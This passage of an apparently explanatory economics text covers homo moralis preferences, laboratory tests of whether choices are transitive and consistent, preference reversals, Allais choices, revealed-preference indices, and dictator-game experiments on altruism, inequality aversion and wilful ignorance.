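The first term is the payoff she actually gets, and the second is what she would get if the other person acted as she does. The weight k, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. She is selfish when k is 0, and when k is 1 she does whatever would be best if everybody did it. Alger and Weibull interpret this second case as an application of Kant's categorical imperative.

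In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Ana's utility is:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3 | 3*k* |
| Ana defects | 5 − 4*k* | 1 |

Cooperating is best against a cooperator once k reaches 1/2, and against a defector once k reaches 1/3. For someone who instead adds a fraction of Ben's payoff to her own, the thresholds were 2/3 and 1/4.

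An altruist thinks about what her act will do to Ben, while *homo moralis* thinks about what would happen if he did the same, even if she knows that he won't. Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet at one of two cafés. They get 2 each if they meet at the good one, 1 each if they meet at the bad one, and nothing if they miss each other. Ana learns that Ben is already at the bad café and can't reach him. If she is an altruist, she joins him. If she is *homo moralis* with *k* above 1/2, she goes to the good café and sits alone, because her utility is 2*k* there and only 1 at the bad café. They both get nothing, when they would have got 1 each if she had joined him.

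In other situations the two motives lead to the same behaviour. Suppose chance gives one person 11 units and the other 1, and each person's private utility is the logarithm of what they end up with. The richer person can give some of hers to the other. According to Alger and Weibull, *homo moralis* gives because, before she knew which role she would get, she would have wanted whoever was richer to share. With k at 1/2, she gives 3. An altruist who puts a weight of 1/2 on the other person's private utility also gives 3, so an observer can't tell the giver's motive from the size of the gift.

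Alger and Weibull derive their formula from a model of evolution. People in a large population meet in pairs, and each person acts on her own utility function without knowing the other's. Types whose behaviour earns higher material payoffs become more common. The important assumption is that people meet others of their own type more often than they would by chance, perhaps because they inherited their preferences or values from the same ancestors and live near each other.

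Suppose everyone defects and gets 1, and a few newcomers arrive who always cooperate. If a newcomer has probability *s* of meeting another newcomer, her average payoff is 3*s*, which is more than 1 if *s* is above 1/3. Suppose instead that everyone cooperates and gets 3, and a few defectors arrive. Their average payoff is 5(1 − *s*) + *s* = 5 − 4*s*, which is less than 3 if *s* is above 1/2. These are the expressions from the table with *s* in place of *k*. A rare newcomer's average payoff always has the same form as the utility of *homo moralis*, because she has probability *s* of meeting someone who acts as she does. So if *k* equals *s*, the existing population already does what would earn a newcomer the most.

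Alger and Weibull prove that this degree of morality is stable against any rare type that would behave differently, as long as there is always a single best response. If people meet at random, s is 0 and selfishness is stable. The result depends on people not knowing each other's preferences. In earlier models where they do know, evolution usually favours something other than selfishness even with random meetings, because a reputation for generosity or spite changes how others behave.

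*Homo moralis* has a utility function, but she doesn't generally satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose Ana and Ben each have to bring either wine or dessert to a picnic, without consulting each other. Each gets 1 if they bring different things and 0 if they bring the same thing. If k is 1, Ana scores each option by what she would get if Ben did the same. Bringing wine and bringing dessert both score 0, but tossing a coin scores 1/2, because if both tossed coins, they would bring different things half the time. Ana is therefore indifferent between wine and dessert but prefers a lottery between them to either, which violates the independence axiom.

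The formula leaves out much of what Sen meant by commitment. It values acts by the material payoffs that would follow if everyone did the same. If Ana promised a dying friend that she would look after his grave, and nobody's payoff depends on whether she does, the formula gives her no reason to keep the promise. It also doesn't represent loyalty to a particular group or the duties of a particular role. Since *homo moralis* always maximises her own utility function, she never acts on a goal that isn't hers.

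The evolutionary argument also can't show that people act from duty. Evolution in the model depends only on material payoffs, so someone who behaves exactly like *homo moralis* for a different reason will do just as well. On Peacock's reading of Sen, whether an act is a commitment depends on the reason for it.

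## Experiments on whether choices are consistent

The coffee drinker's preferences form a cycle because she ignores two small differences in sweetness but notices the large one. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce the same pattern in the laboratory with five gambles that each paid a prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize in dollars | Expected value |
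|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | 5.00 | 1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | 4.75 | 1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | 4.50 | 1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | 4.25 | 1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | 4.00 | 1.83 |

Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number but the odds only as the black part of a disc, so it was easy to see that 5 dollars is more than 4.75 but hard to tell 7/24 from 8/24. Tversky expected that some people would choose the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the table but the better odds when comparing a with e, which would make their preferences circular.

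He began with a preliminary session of 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who already leaned this way. They had preferred the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, and had preferred e to a. The eight then attended one session a week for five weeks, choosing between the gambles in each pair 20 times in all. At the end of every session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

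The first of these students chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but a over e only 3 times. Six of the eight made circular majority choices, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. One student described his rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it. When asked whether it might lead to circular preferences, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

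Tversky wanted to know whether reliable circles can occur at all, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that he picked his subjects. But we can't estimate how common circles are from his eight students. When he gave a short version of the test to 36 other students, 13 met his screening criterion. Only 6 met it when he widened the gaps between the odds, and 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes.

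In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky again screened 36 people, kept 15, and adjusted the applicants' scores to match the smallest difference in ability each person seemed to care about. About 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants produced circular choices, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from people with transitive preferences whose answers sometimes varied. One student, shown his circular choices, said he must have made a mistake, but then called the rule behind them reasonable.

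### Changing one's mind or going in circles

People often answer the same question differently when they hear it twice. Tversky therefore counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) shows how this can mislead. In its example, an academic adviser meets a student three times a week. The student offers two of three places on campus, and the adviser picks whichever is nearer to the room where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building each day, so her rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her preferences are transitive every day, but her majority choices form a cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox with days in place of voters.

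A better test asks what choices a person could make if her ranking varied but was always transitive. Suppose she picks A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time. Each preference is missing at most 10 per cent of the time, so she must prefer A to C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general, if P stands for how often she picks the first option over the second:

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

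The adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 equals the limit of 1. Someone who picks A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. He fails even though his most frequent choice in each pair of places fits the ranking A, B, C.

Tversky's first student fails this test too. The student chose a over d 45 per cent of the time, d over e 85 per cent and a over e 15 per cent, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But the student answered each question only 20 times, and a person whose true probabilities satisfied all the inequalities could easily give these answers by chance. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky's own statistical test was wrong for this kind of hypothesis. When they used a correct test, only one of his violations remained significant. Regenwetter and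 colleagues also find only one significant violation using their inequalities. Six of the eight students break at least one inequality, but only one student does so by more than chance would explain.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. The students chose between modern equivalents of Tversky's gambles, between cash gambles with equal expected values, and between chances of winning prizes such as coffees or film rentals. Each student faced each pair 20 times, with unrelated gambles in between to make earlier answers harder to remember. Of the 54 sets of choices (three from each student), two broke the inequalities significantly, about as many as would be expected by chance at a 5 per cent significance level. Both came from the same student.

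A test that rarely finds violations might be weak. To check, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 patterns of choice probabilities at random from those that break the inequalities, and simulated 20 answers per question from each. The test detected 77 per cent of them. Many random patterns are far from anything a consistent person would do, though, so the test could detect mild circles less often.

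Passing the test also doesn't prove that preferences are transitive. A person might prefer x to y, y to z and z to x on half of her days, and have the reverse preferences on the others. She never has a consistent ranking, yet she picks each option half the time against each of the others, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is below the limit of 1. To detect the inconsistency, an experimenter has to look at which answers she gives together on the same day. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts two approaches to such data. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that people draw a ranking afresh for each choice. The other approach assumes that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions but sometimes answers by mistake. Asking each question twice within a block then gives an estimate of the error rate.

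Explaining inconsistent choices as mistakes can also require implausibly high error rates. In 1993, Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated some experiments that seemed to show circular preferences, and explained the results by transitive preferences plus mistakes. Their explanation required people to make mistakes more than a quarter of the time on some choices.

### What response times add

Choice frequencies alone may never settle whether circles come from people's preferences or only from mistakes, so Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, also use response times. People tend to choose more slowly and make more mistakes when two options are almost equally good. If circles came only from mistakes, they should contain some slow choices.

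Their method counts x as preferred to y if, within every time limit, such as one second or two seconds, the person chooses x at least as often as y. They prove that, when this holds, the person prefers x in any model that fits the data and in which noise averages out to zero and stronger preferences produce faster answers, whatever the shape of the noise distribution.

One student in an earlier experiment chose between a 41 per cent chance of 400 dollars, a 38 per cent chance of 425 and a 35 per cent chance of 450. The student took the 400 over the 425 in 65 per cent of trials, the 425 over the 450 in 90 per cent, and the 450 over the 400 in 60 per cent. All three preferences pass the deadline test, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a real circle. It runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's, because this student chose the better odds when the prizes were close and the bigger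 prize when they were further apart.

They applied the method to two existing data sets, one with 60 people who each made 960 choices and one with 30 people who each made 200 choices in a brain scanner. For every loop of gambles in which preferences could in principle be circular, they checked whether the response times revealed all the preferences. The response times did so for 21 per cent of the loops in the first data set and 54 per cent in the second. For the average person, 19 per cent of those loops were circular in the first data set and 14 per cent in the second. People differed widely, and in the second data set the share ranged from none to half.

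Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that this settles the debate. It does make noise a less plausible explanation, especially as most of the majority circles in both data sets consisted entirely of choices faster than the person's median. But the theorem concerns a person's true probabilities and response times, which the experimenters can only estimate from a sample. The student who took the 450 over the 400 in 60 per cent of trials did so about 12 times in 20, and a fair coin would land heads at least that often about a quarter of the time. The method also treats a quick answer as a sign of a strong preference, but someone may answer quickly because she is looking only at the prizes.

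Comparing options one feature at a time may cause circular preferences. Tversky described a person who weighs the differences between options on each feature and adds them up, much as people do ticket by ticket in regret theory. If she weighs every difference in proportion to its size, she is in effect giving each option its own score, so her preferences are never circular. He proved that with three or more features, any other way of weighing differences produces a circle among some options. With two features, she can avoid circles only by weighing differences the same way on both, apart from a change of units. So people can have circular preferences without ignoring any differences. *Violations of transitive preference* (2024) develops a simplified version of this model and compares it with the rule of ignoring small differences.

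Tversky thought people would be more likely to score each option separately if they saw the options one after another. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) tests a related idea in three experiments, using the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommended. It reports some violations of transitivity, but people were much more consistent when the display made it easy to take in each option as a whole. If changing the layout can remove many of the circular choices, those choices probably reflect how people compare options more than any settled circular preference.

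### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The way an experimenter asks a question can matter even more than the layout. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott used two bets, each worth about 3.85 dollars on average. The safe bet wins 4 dollars with a probability of 35/36 and otherwise loses 1 dollar. The long shot wins 16 dollars with a probability of 11/36 and otherwise loses 1.50 dollars. Many people choose the safe bet but ask for a higher price to sell the long shot.

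The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had reported this "preference reversal" in 1971. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 people priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Grether and Plott suspected that the effect would disappear under proper economic conditions, and designed their experiments to rule out explanations such as confusion, careless answers to hypothetical questions and a habit of asking high prices. But when people chose the safe bet, they still priced the long shot higher well over half the time without real payments, and roughly 70 per cent of the time with them.

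Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, notes that the effect seems to imply either circular preferences or a failure of "procedure invariance", the assumption that different ways of asking reveal the same preference. Suppose Ana chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at 4 dollars and the long shot at 6. If she considers each price exactly as good as the bet, then her preferences are circular, because she prefers the long shot to 5 dollars, 5 dollars to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. But her preferences may not be circular if her prices measure something different from her choices.

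Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by asking people to choose between each bet and a sum between their two prices, such as the 5 dollars. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circles. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot. They valued it at 6 dollars, for example, but preferred 5 dollars to it. Perhaps naming a sum of money draws attention to the sum one could win. Reversals might also come from violating the independence axiom. Charles Holt, and separately Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, pointed out in the 1980s that Grether and Plott's method of paying people encourages honest prices only if their preferences satisfy that axiom. The 1990 design avoided this problem.

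Noise also contributes to preference reversals. Alós-Ferrer, Granic and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, found that choices took longer when they were part of a reversal, which fits a combination of uncertain valuations and overpriced long shots. If Ana always picks the safe bet but her prices vary so much that a fifth of them favour the long shot, she will seem to reverse her preference a fifth of the time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) works out which combinations of choices and valuations stable preferences could produce when there is noise. If people can differ from one another in almost any respect, most combinations are possible, so a simple gap between choices and valuations is very little evidence against stable preferences. But the paper also finds that stable preferences can't explain the results of some recent experiments.

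### Allais's choices and present bias

The choices Allais described are harder to explain as noise. In his own version, the first choice is between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 500 million, an 89 per cent chance of 100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 100 million and a 10 per cent chance of 500 million. As in the earlier example with smaller prizes, no utility function fits someone who chooses the certain sum first and then the 10 per cent chance of 500 million, because 0.11 × u(100) would have to be both greater and less than 0.10 × u(500).

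In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people the smaller version with 2,400 and 2,500 dollars. In the first choice, 82 per cent took the certain 2,400, but in the second, only 17 per cent took the safer gamble. If everyone has a stable preference that satisfies independence, and picks the option they prefer at least half the time, then at most 34 per cent can prefer the safer option, because at least half of those people would have taken it in the second choice. But the first choice requires at least 64 per cent to prefer it. Even if all of them took it, the other 36 per cent would have to take it half the time to bring the total to 82.

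A team led by Kai Ruggeri repeated Kahneman and Tversky's study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held up for 94 per cent of the questions, though the effects were often weaker. But the questions were hypothetical. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reviewed experiments on Allais's paradox in 2022 and found that it was fragile. Large hypothetical prizes made it more likely, and people with a few real dollars at stake don't reliably show it.

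The strength of present bias is more in question than its existence. A meta-analysis by Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang (2021) combined estimates of β from 62 papers. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, where 1 means no present bias. Studies that found a strong bias seemed more likely to be published, and correcting for this raised the overall average to 0.87. Ana's β of 0.5 is therefore extreme. With a β of 0.82 and no other impatience, she would still take 10 today over 12 tomorrow, because 0.82 × 12 is 9.84, but she would wait for 15.

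Experiments with money have a weakness, because someone who gets 10 dollars today needn't spend it today. If she can borrow and save freely, she should take whichever payment is worth more at the going interest rate, however much she loves immediate pleasure. She might also take the early payment because she isn't sure the experimenter will pay her later.

### Testing choices with prices

Economists can test whether choices are consistent by looking at what a person buys at different prices, without asking about pairs or repeating a question. Suppose Ana has 10 dollars to spend on apples and bread each week. In the first week, an apple costs 1 dollar and a loaf costs 2, and she buys two apples and four loaves. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and she buys four apples and two loaves.

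| | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two apples, four loaves | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Four apples, two loaves | 8 | 10 (bought) |

In the first week she could have bought the second basket and kept 2 dollars. If she always prefers more to less, she must prefer the first basket to the second. But in the second week she could have bought the first basket and kept 2 dollars, so she must also prefer the second to the first.

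The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such choices and longer chains of them. If a person's purchases show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one basket is at least as good as another, she must not buy the second when the first costs less than she is spending. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when it fits some utility function that increases with every good.

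Almost everyone breaks the axiom occasionally, so Afriat also proposed an index of how serious the violations are. It is based on how much of each budget we would have to ignore for the contradictions to disappear, and a perfectly consistent person scores 1. If we count only the baskets Ana could have bought with less than 8 dollars, neither purchase shows a preference over the other basket, so her index is 0.8. Removing one comparison is enough to break a circle, so if the first basket had cost 9 dollars in the second week, her index would be 0.9, because ignoring a tenth of the budget would remove that week's comparison.

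Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used this index in 2014 to test 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. Each member divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at different prices, knowing that only one account, chosen at random with equal odds, would pay out. The average index was 0.88. People with more education and higher incomes were more consistent, and so were men and younger people. A household whose main decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth on average, after allowing for differences in income, education and family structure.

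This link suggests that the index reflects something about how people handle money outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that inconsistency makes people poorer. People who manage more wealth may have had more practice with such problems, or something else, such as how carefully people attend to numbers, may affect both consistency and wealth.

The index also measures less than its name might suggest. With only two goods, ordinary transitivity adds little to the test, because any longer circle comes with a direct contradiction between two baskets. *Transitivity of preferences*, by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, works out in general which prices and incomes let choices violate transitivity without such a contradiction. A researcher who wants to find circles like the coffee drinker's has to use more than two goods and choose the budgets carefully.

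A person can get a perfect score and still choose badly. Suppose Ben puts his whole budget into the second account every time. His choices fit a utility function that counts only the money in that account, so he scores 1. But when a budget would buy either 100 dollars in the first account or 50 in the second, he takes an even chance of 50 dollars over an even chance of 100. To address this problem, Choi and colleagues computed a second score. For every choice a person made, they added its mirror image, with the two accounts and their prices swapped. The accounts were equally likely to pay, so swapping them shouldn't matter. Ben's choices contradict their mirror images whenever he puts everything into the more expensive account.

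## Experiments on giving to others

In a dictator game, one person, called the dictator, gets some money and decides how much of it to give to somebody else, who has no say. The two are usually anonymous and never meet again, so the dictator has nothing to gain by being generous. A dictator who cares only about her own money will keep it all. Yet Fehr and Charness report in *Social Preferences* (2024) that dictators give away about 20 per cent on average.

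Experimenters can't tell from a single gift whether a dictator's preferences are consistent, because any one choice fits some utility function. They have to vary the cost of giving and check whether the same utility function fits all her choices.

### Changing the price of giving

In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) applied the generalised axiom of revealed preference to gifts, treating the dictator's money and the other person's money as the two goods. In their experiment, 176 economics students each divided tokens with an anonymous fellow student. In one decision, a student had 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if she kept them and 2 points each if she passed them on. In another, she had 40 tokens, worth 3 points each if she kept them and 1 point each if she passed them on. Each point was worth 10 cents. Most students made eight such decisions and the other 34 made eleven,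 knowing that the experimenters would pick one at random and carry it out.

Of the 176 students, 158 satisfied the axiom exactly. For most of the others, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction, and only three had a consistency index below 0.95. Andreoni and Miller concluded that over 98 per cent of the students chose as if they were maximising a utility function.

That figure is weak evidence of consistency because there were so few decisions. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2005), in *Individual Preferences for Giving*, found that random choices from the eight budgets have an average index of 0.91. The pass rate is more informative, since about 90 per cent of the students passed exactly and only 22 per cent of people choosing at random would have.

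Three simple rules account exactly for the choices of 76 students. Andreoni and Miller assigned the remaining students to whichever rule came closest.

| Rule | Followed exactly | Followed exactly or approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 23% | 47% |
| Make the two payoffs equal | 14% | 30% |
| Give each token to whoever gets more from it | 6% | 22% |

A selfish student keeps all 60 tokens. A student who wants equal payoffs keeps 40 and passes 20, so that each person gets 40 points. A student who wants the largest total passes all 60, and the other person gets 120 points. All three are consistent, but they disagree about what a good division is.

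The students who made eleven decisions also made a different kind of choice, in which the experimenters fixed how many points each person got and the student decided how many cents a point was worth, from 0 to 10. If she had 10 points and the other student had 130, a lower value would cost her a little and the other student a lot. Eight of the 34 students chose less than the maximum at least once, mostly when they had fewer points than the other student. A well-behaved utility function could still explain every choice by four of them, provided that the other person's money sometimes counted against an outcome, but the other four chose inconsistently.

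Fisman and colleagues gave 76 Berkeley students 50 decisions each. In each decision, the student picked a point on a graph of a new budget, which the computer drew at random. Fifty decisions gave the students many chances to violate the axiom, and only eight satisfied it exactly. All eight kept everything every time. But the students as a group were far more consistent than chance would explain. Of the 76, 71 per cent scored above 0.90 on the consistency index, compared with only 12 of 25,000 simulated people who chose at random. The simulated people averaged 0.60.

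They then estimated a separate utility function for each of 45 students, leaving out those who were almost entirely selfish or too inconsistent:

U = [s × ownʳ + (1 − s) × otherʳ]^(1/r)

"Own" and "other" are the two people's payoffs, *s* is the weight on the student's own payoff, and *r* measures how she trades off a larger total against a more equal division. If *r* is 1, she cares only about the weighted total, and the lower *r* is, the more she cares about whoever gets less. Twenty-four students had a positive *r* and spent a larger share of their budgets on the other person when giving was cheap. Sixteen had a negative *r* and spent a larger share when giving was expensive, because it then took more of the budget to keep the payoffs close. The remaining five had an *r* close to 0, which means spending the same share whatever giving costs.

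*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) added budgets shared among three people. These budgets separate how much someone is willing to give up from how she would divide money between two others.

### Inequality, totals and the worst-off

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike inequality, both when they have less than others and when they have more. For two people, their formula is:

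U = own money − b × (amount behind) − a × (amount ahead)

Suppose Ana has 10 units to divide with Ben, and her *a* is 0.6 and her *b* is 0.5. Each unit she gives lowers her own payoff by 1 and reduces her lead by 2, which is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to her. She therefore keeps giving until they have 5 each. If her *a* were below 0.5, she would give nothing. The formula therefore predicts that dictators will give either half or nothing, except for those who are exactly indifferent. In fact, many give something in between. In later versions, the dislike of inequality changes more gradually.

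The other parameter, *b*, explains why people sometimes pay to make others worse off. In an ultimatum game, the second person can refuse the proposed division, and then neither gets anything. If Ben offers Ana 2 units out of 10, accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1, so she refuses and gets 0. With the same utility function, Ana would share her own money equally and destroy Ben's.

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, thought the dislike of inequality was overrated. In the games that had inspired such formulas, people could usually lower someone's payoff only after that person had treated them badly, and only in ways that also reduced inequality. Their behaviour could equally have been retaliation. Charness and Rabin proposed that people care about the total payoff and about the person who has least:

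U = (1 − w) × own money + w × [m × lowest payoff + (1 − m) × total payoff]

The weight *w* measures how much someone cares about the group's welfare, and *m* measures how much of that concern is for the worst-off person. Suppose *w* is 0.7 and *m* is 0.5. Keeping all 10 units then scores 3 + 0.7 × (0 + 5) = 6.5, and an equal split scores 1.5 + 0.7 × (2.5 + 5) = 6.75. With these weights, Ana also splits the money equally. To tell the two formulas apart, we need another option, such as one in which she gets 4 and Ben gets 10.

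| Ana's and Ben's payoffs | Utility under Fehr and Schmidt | Utility under Charness and Rabin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 6.75 |
| 4 and 10 | 1 | 7.5 |

Ana would never give up 1 unit to put Ben ahead of her under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, but she would under Charness and Rabin's, because their total rises by 4.

Charness and Rabin tested choices about giving to others in 29 small games with 467 participants. In one game, a person chose between 400 units for each player and 400 for herself with 750 for the other player. Sixty-nine per cent gave the other player 750. This is evidence against a dislike of having less than the other player, but it doesn't show generosity, because the choice cost them nothing. In a similar game, half of the participants accepted 375 instead of 400 to raise the other player's payoff from 400 to 750.

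Participants also lowered other people's payoffs more often when this increased inequality than when it reduced inequality. Some did so after the other person had acted selfishly, and others stopped making sacrifices for someone who had refused to make one. Charness and Rabin therefore included a term that changes the weight on another person's payoff if that person has misbehaved. They did not claim to have refuted the theory that people dislike inequality. Fehr and Schmidt's model required only about 40 per cent of people to be strongly averse to inequality.

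### Caring about money instead of utility

Ana cares about how much money Ben gets, which the experimenter controls, and neither formula contains Ben's utility. Sobel (2005), in *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, likewise defines altruistic preferences as those that increase with other people's material consumption.

This avoids the problem of coupled utilities, because Ben's 5 dollars remain 5 dollars however he feels about Ana. It also avoids the problem Dziewulski and Woźny raised about choosing a scale for Ben's utility, because money already has one.

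The disadvantage of these formulas is that they leave out what Ben wants. Suppose Ana adds half of Ben's payoff to her own. She would give up 1 unit to move from 5 each to 4 for her and 10 for him, because half of his gain is 2.5. Now suppose that Ben dislikes being ahead, with an *a* of 0.6. His 10 units are then worth only 10 − 0.6 × 6 = 6.4 to him, up from 5, so he gains 1.4. If Ana added half of his utility instead of half of his payoff, she would refuse, since half of 1.4 is less than 1.

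A dictator game also can't show whether Ana cares about Ben directly or only because Cleo does.

### How strong the concern is

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles of the two parameters in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The averages were 0.47 for *b*, the dislike of being behind, and 0.33 for *a*, the dislike of being ahead. Around 40 per cent of the estimates of *b* were zero or negative, so people in those studies didn't mind being behind or were even glad that others had more. They found no compelling evidence that selective publication had produced the averages.

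These averages don't describe a typical person. Someone with an *a* of 0.33 would give nothing in a dictator game, because the reduction in inequality from each unit she gave away would be worth only 0.66 units to her. In Fehr and Schmidt's original calibration, 40 per cent of people have an *a* of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or 0. The first group would give half and everyone else nothing, so the average gift would be 20 per cent. This matches the usual average in experiments, though no one in the model gives that amount.

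The share of each type depends heavily on who takes part. Fehr and Charness compare studies that asked people to choose between an equal division and various unequal ones. Among students, 29 to 58 per cent were selfish, and 7 to 12 per cent disliked both being ahead and being behind. In broader samples from Denmark, Germany and the United States, 5 to 20 per cent were selfish, and 23 to 68 per cent disliked both being ahead and being behind. Charness and Rabin's participants may therefore have cared less about equality than most people do. Studying economics might also matter, since in other experiments non-economists put more weight on equality, relative to the total, than economists did.

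### Gifts that disappear when taking is allowed

If people have a stable ranking of payoffs, adding an option should change their choice only if they prefer the new option. In 2007 the economist John List tested this with a game in which two people each had 5 dollars and one of them, the dictator, had another 5 to divide. He let some dictators also take money from the other person.

| What the dictator could do | Share who gave something |
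|---|---|
| Give up to 5 dollars | 71% |
| Give up to 5 dollars or take 1 | 35% |
| Give up to 5 dollars or take up to 5 | 10% |

Suppose Ana would give 1 dollar if she couldn't take any. She must prefer this to giving nothing. If she were also allowed to take a dollar, she might take it, but she shouldn't switch to doing nothing, because she could already have done that. So the share of people who neither give nor take shouldn't rise. In List's experiment it rose from 29 per cent to about 45 per cent when dictators could take a dollar. Different people took part in each version, so this compares groups and doesn't show that anyone changed her mind. People who switched from giving to taking would also be hard to explain, since they would have to rank both giving and taking above leaving things as they were.

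When both people had worked for their money, about two thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took, even though they could have taken everything. They seem to have respected what the other person had earned, which a formula containing only the two payoffs can't represent.

Nicholas Bardsley reported a similar effect of letting people take money in 2008. In 2013 Alexander Cappelen and colleagues found it among adults from the general Danish population, even when it was clear who was entitled to the money. The effect is therefore not limited to students or to cases where ownership is unclear.

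### Choosing not to know

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang varied what dictators knew in a 2007 experiment, which Fehr and Charness describe. In the basic version, the dictator could choose either 6 dollars for herself and 1 for the other person, or 5 dollars for each of them. Seventy-four per cent chose the equal split.

In the other version, dictators saw that their own payoff would be 6 or 5, but not what the other person would get. There were two equally likely possibilities.

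| Dictator's payoff | Other person's payoff if interests conflict | Other person's payoff if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The dictator could find out which column applied by clicking a button, at no cost. When interests conflicted, only half of the dictators clicked, and 75 per cent of those chose 5 each. Everyone who didn't click took the 6, so only 37.5 per cent chose the fair division overall.

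This is hard to reconcile with a stable concern for outcomes. With an *a* of 0.6, Ana's utility is 5 when she and Ben get 5 each, and 6 − 0.6 × 5 = 3 when she gets 6 and he gets 1. If she clicks, she can take the 6 when it is harmless and choose 5 each when it isn't. If she takes the 6 without clicking, she has an even chance of ending up with a utility of 3 instead of 5. Clicking is free and raises her utility by 1 on average.

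Later experiments found the same but smaller effect. A meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues, with about 6,500 participants, found that 57 per cent made the generous choice when they knew the payoffs, compared with 41 per cent when they had to click to find out. Zachary Grossman showed in 2014 that the way dictators are offered the information affects how many stay ignorant. About 45 per cent stayed ignorant when they had to click to see the payoffs, 25 per cent when they had to choose actively between seeing them and not, and 3 per cent when they had to click to avoid seeing them.

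### Image, norms and the laboratory

Perhaps altruism is inconsistent, and people apply one ranking when they can only give and another when they can also take. This would explain List's results, but we can't use it to predict what people will do in the next experiment unless we know what makes them switch.

Another explanation is that people care about looking generous, to others or to themselves. In a model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, a person's utility depends on her concern for others, the cost of helping, and what an observer would infer about her from her choice. The observer may be her later self. If Ana has only a weak concern for Ben, she might still choose 5 each when she knows the payoffs, because taking the 6 would show that she is selfish. If she hasn't looked, taking the 6 is weaker evidence of selfishness, because it might have been harmless to Ben. This explanation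 works only if she doesn't count her refusal to look as further evidence that she is selfish.

Christine Exley and Judd Kessler tested the self-image explanation in 2023 by asking people to divide money between two others. These people had no selfish motive to hide, so if ignorance serves to hide selfishness, they should all have clicked to see the information. But removing the selfish motive eliminated only 14 to 34 per cent of the information avoidance, depending on the study. Self-image can therefore explain only a minority of these choices, and most of the avoidance came from other causes, such as inattention, confusion, or reluctance to trade one person's payoff against another's.

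The evidence that people care about what others think is stronger. James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim gave dictators 20 dollars to divide and told them that everyone would learn who they were and what the other person got. In some rounds, a random draw could override the dictator's decision and leave the other person with nothing, and nobody would know whether it had. When there was no chance of an override, 57 per cent of the dictators split the money equally. When the chance was 50 per cent, 28 per cent did, and the other 72 per cent gave nothing. When an override would give the other person 1 dollar instead of nothing, about 45 per cent of the dictators gave exactly 1 dollar.

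A dictator who cares only about payoffs should ignore the possibility that chance will override her choice, because her choice matters only when it isn't overridden. This follows from the independence axiom, since chance mixes the same outcome into both of her options. The dictators violated the axiom if we describe outcomes only by how much money each person gets. But their preferences may be consistent if outcomes also include what others will think of them, because the two options are then no longer mixed with the same outcome.

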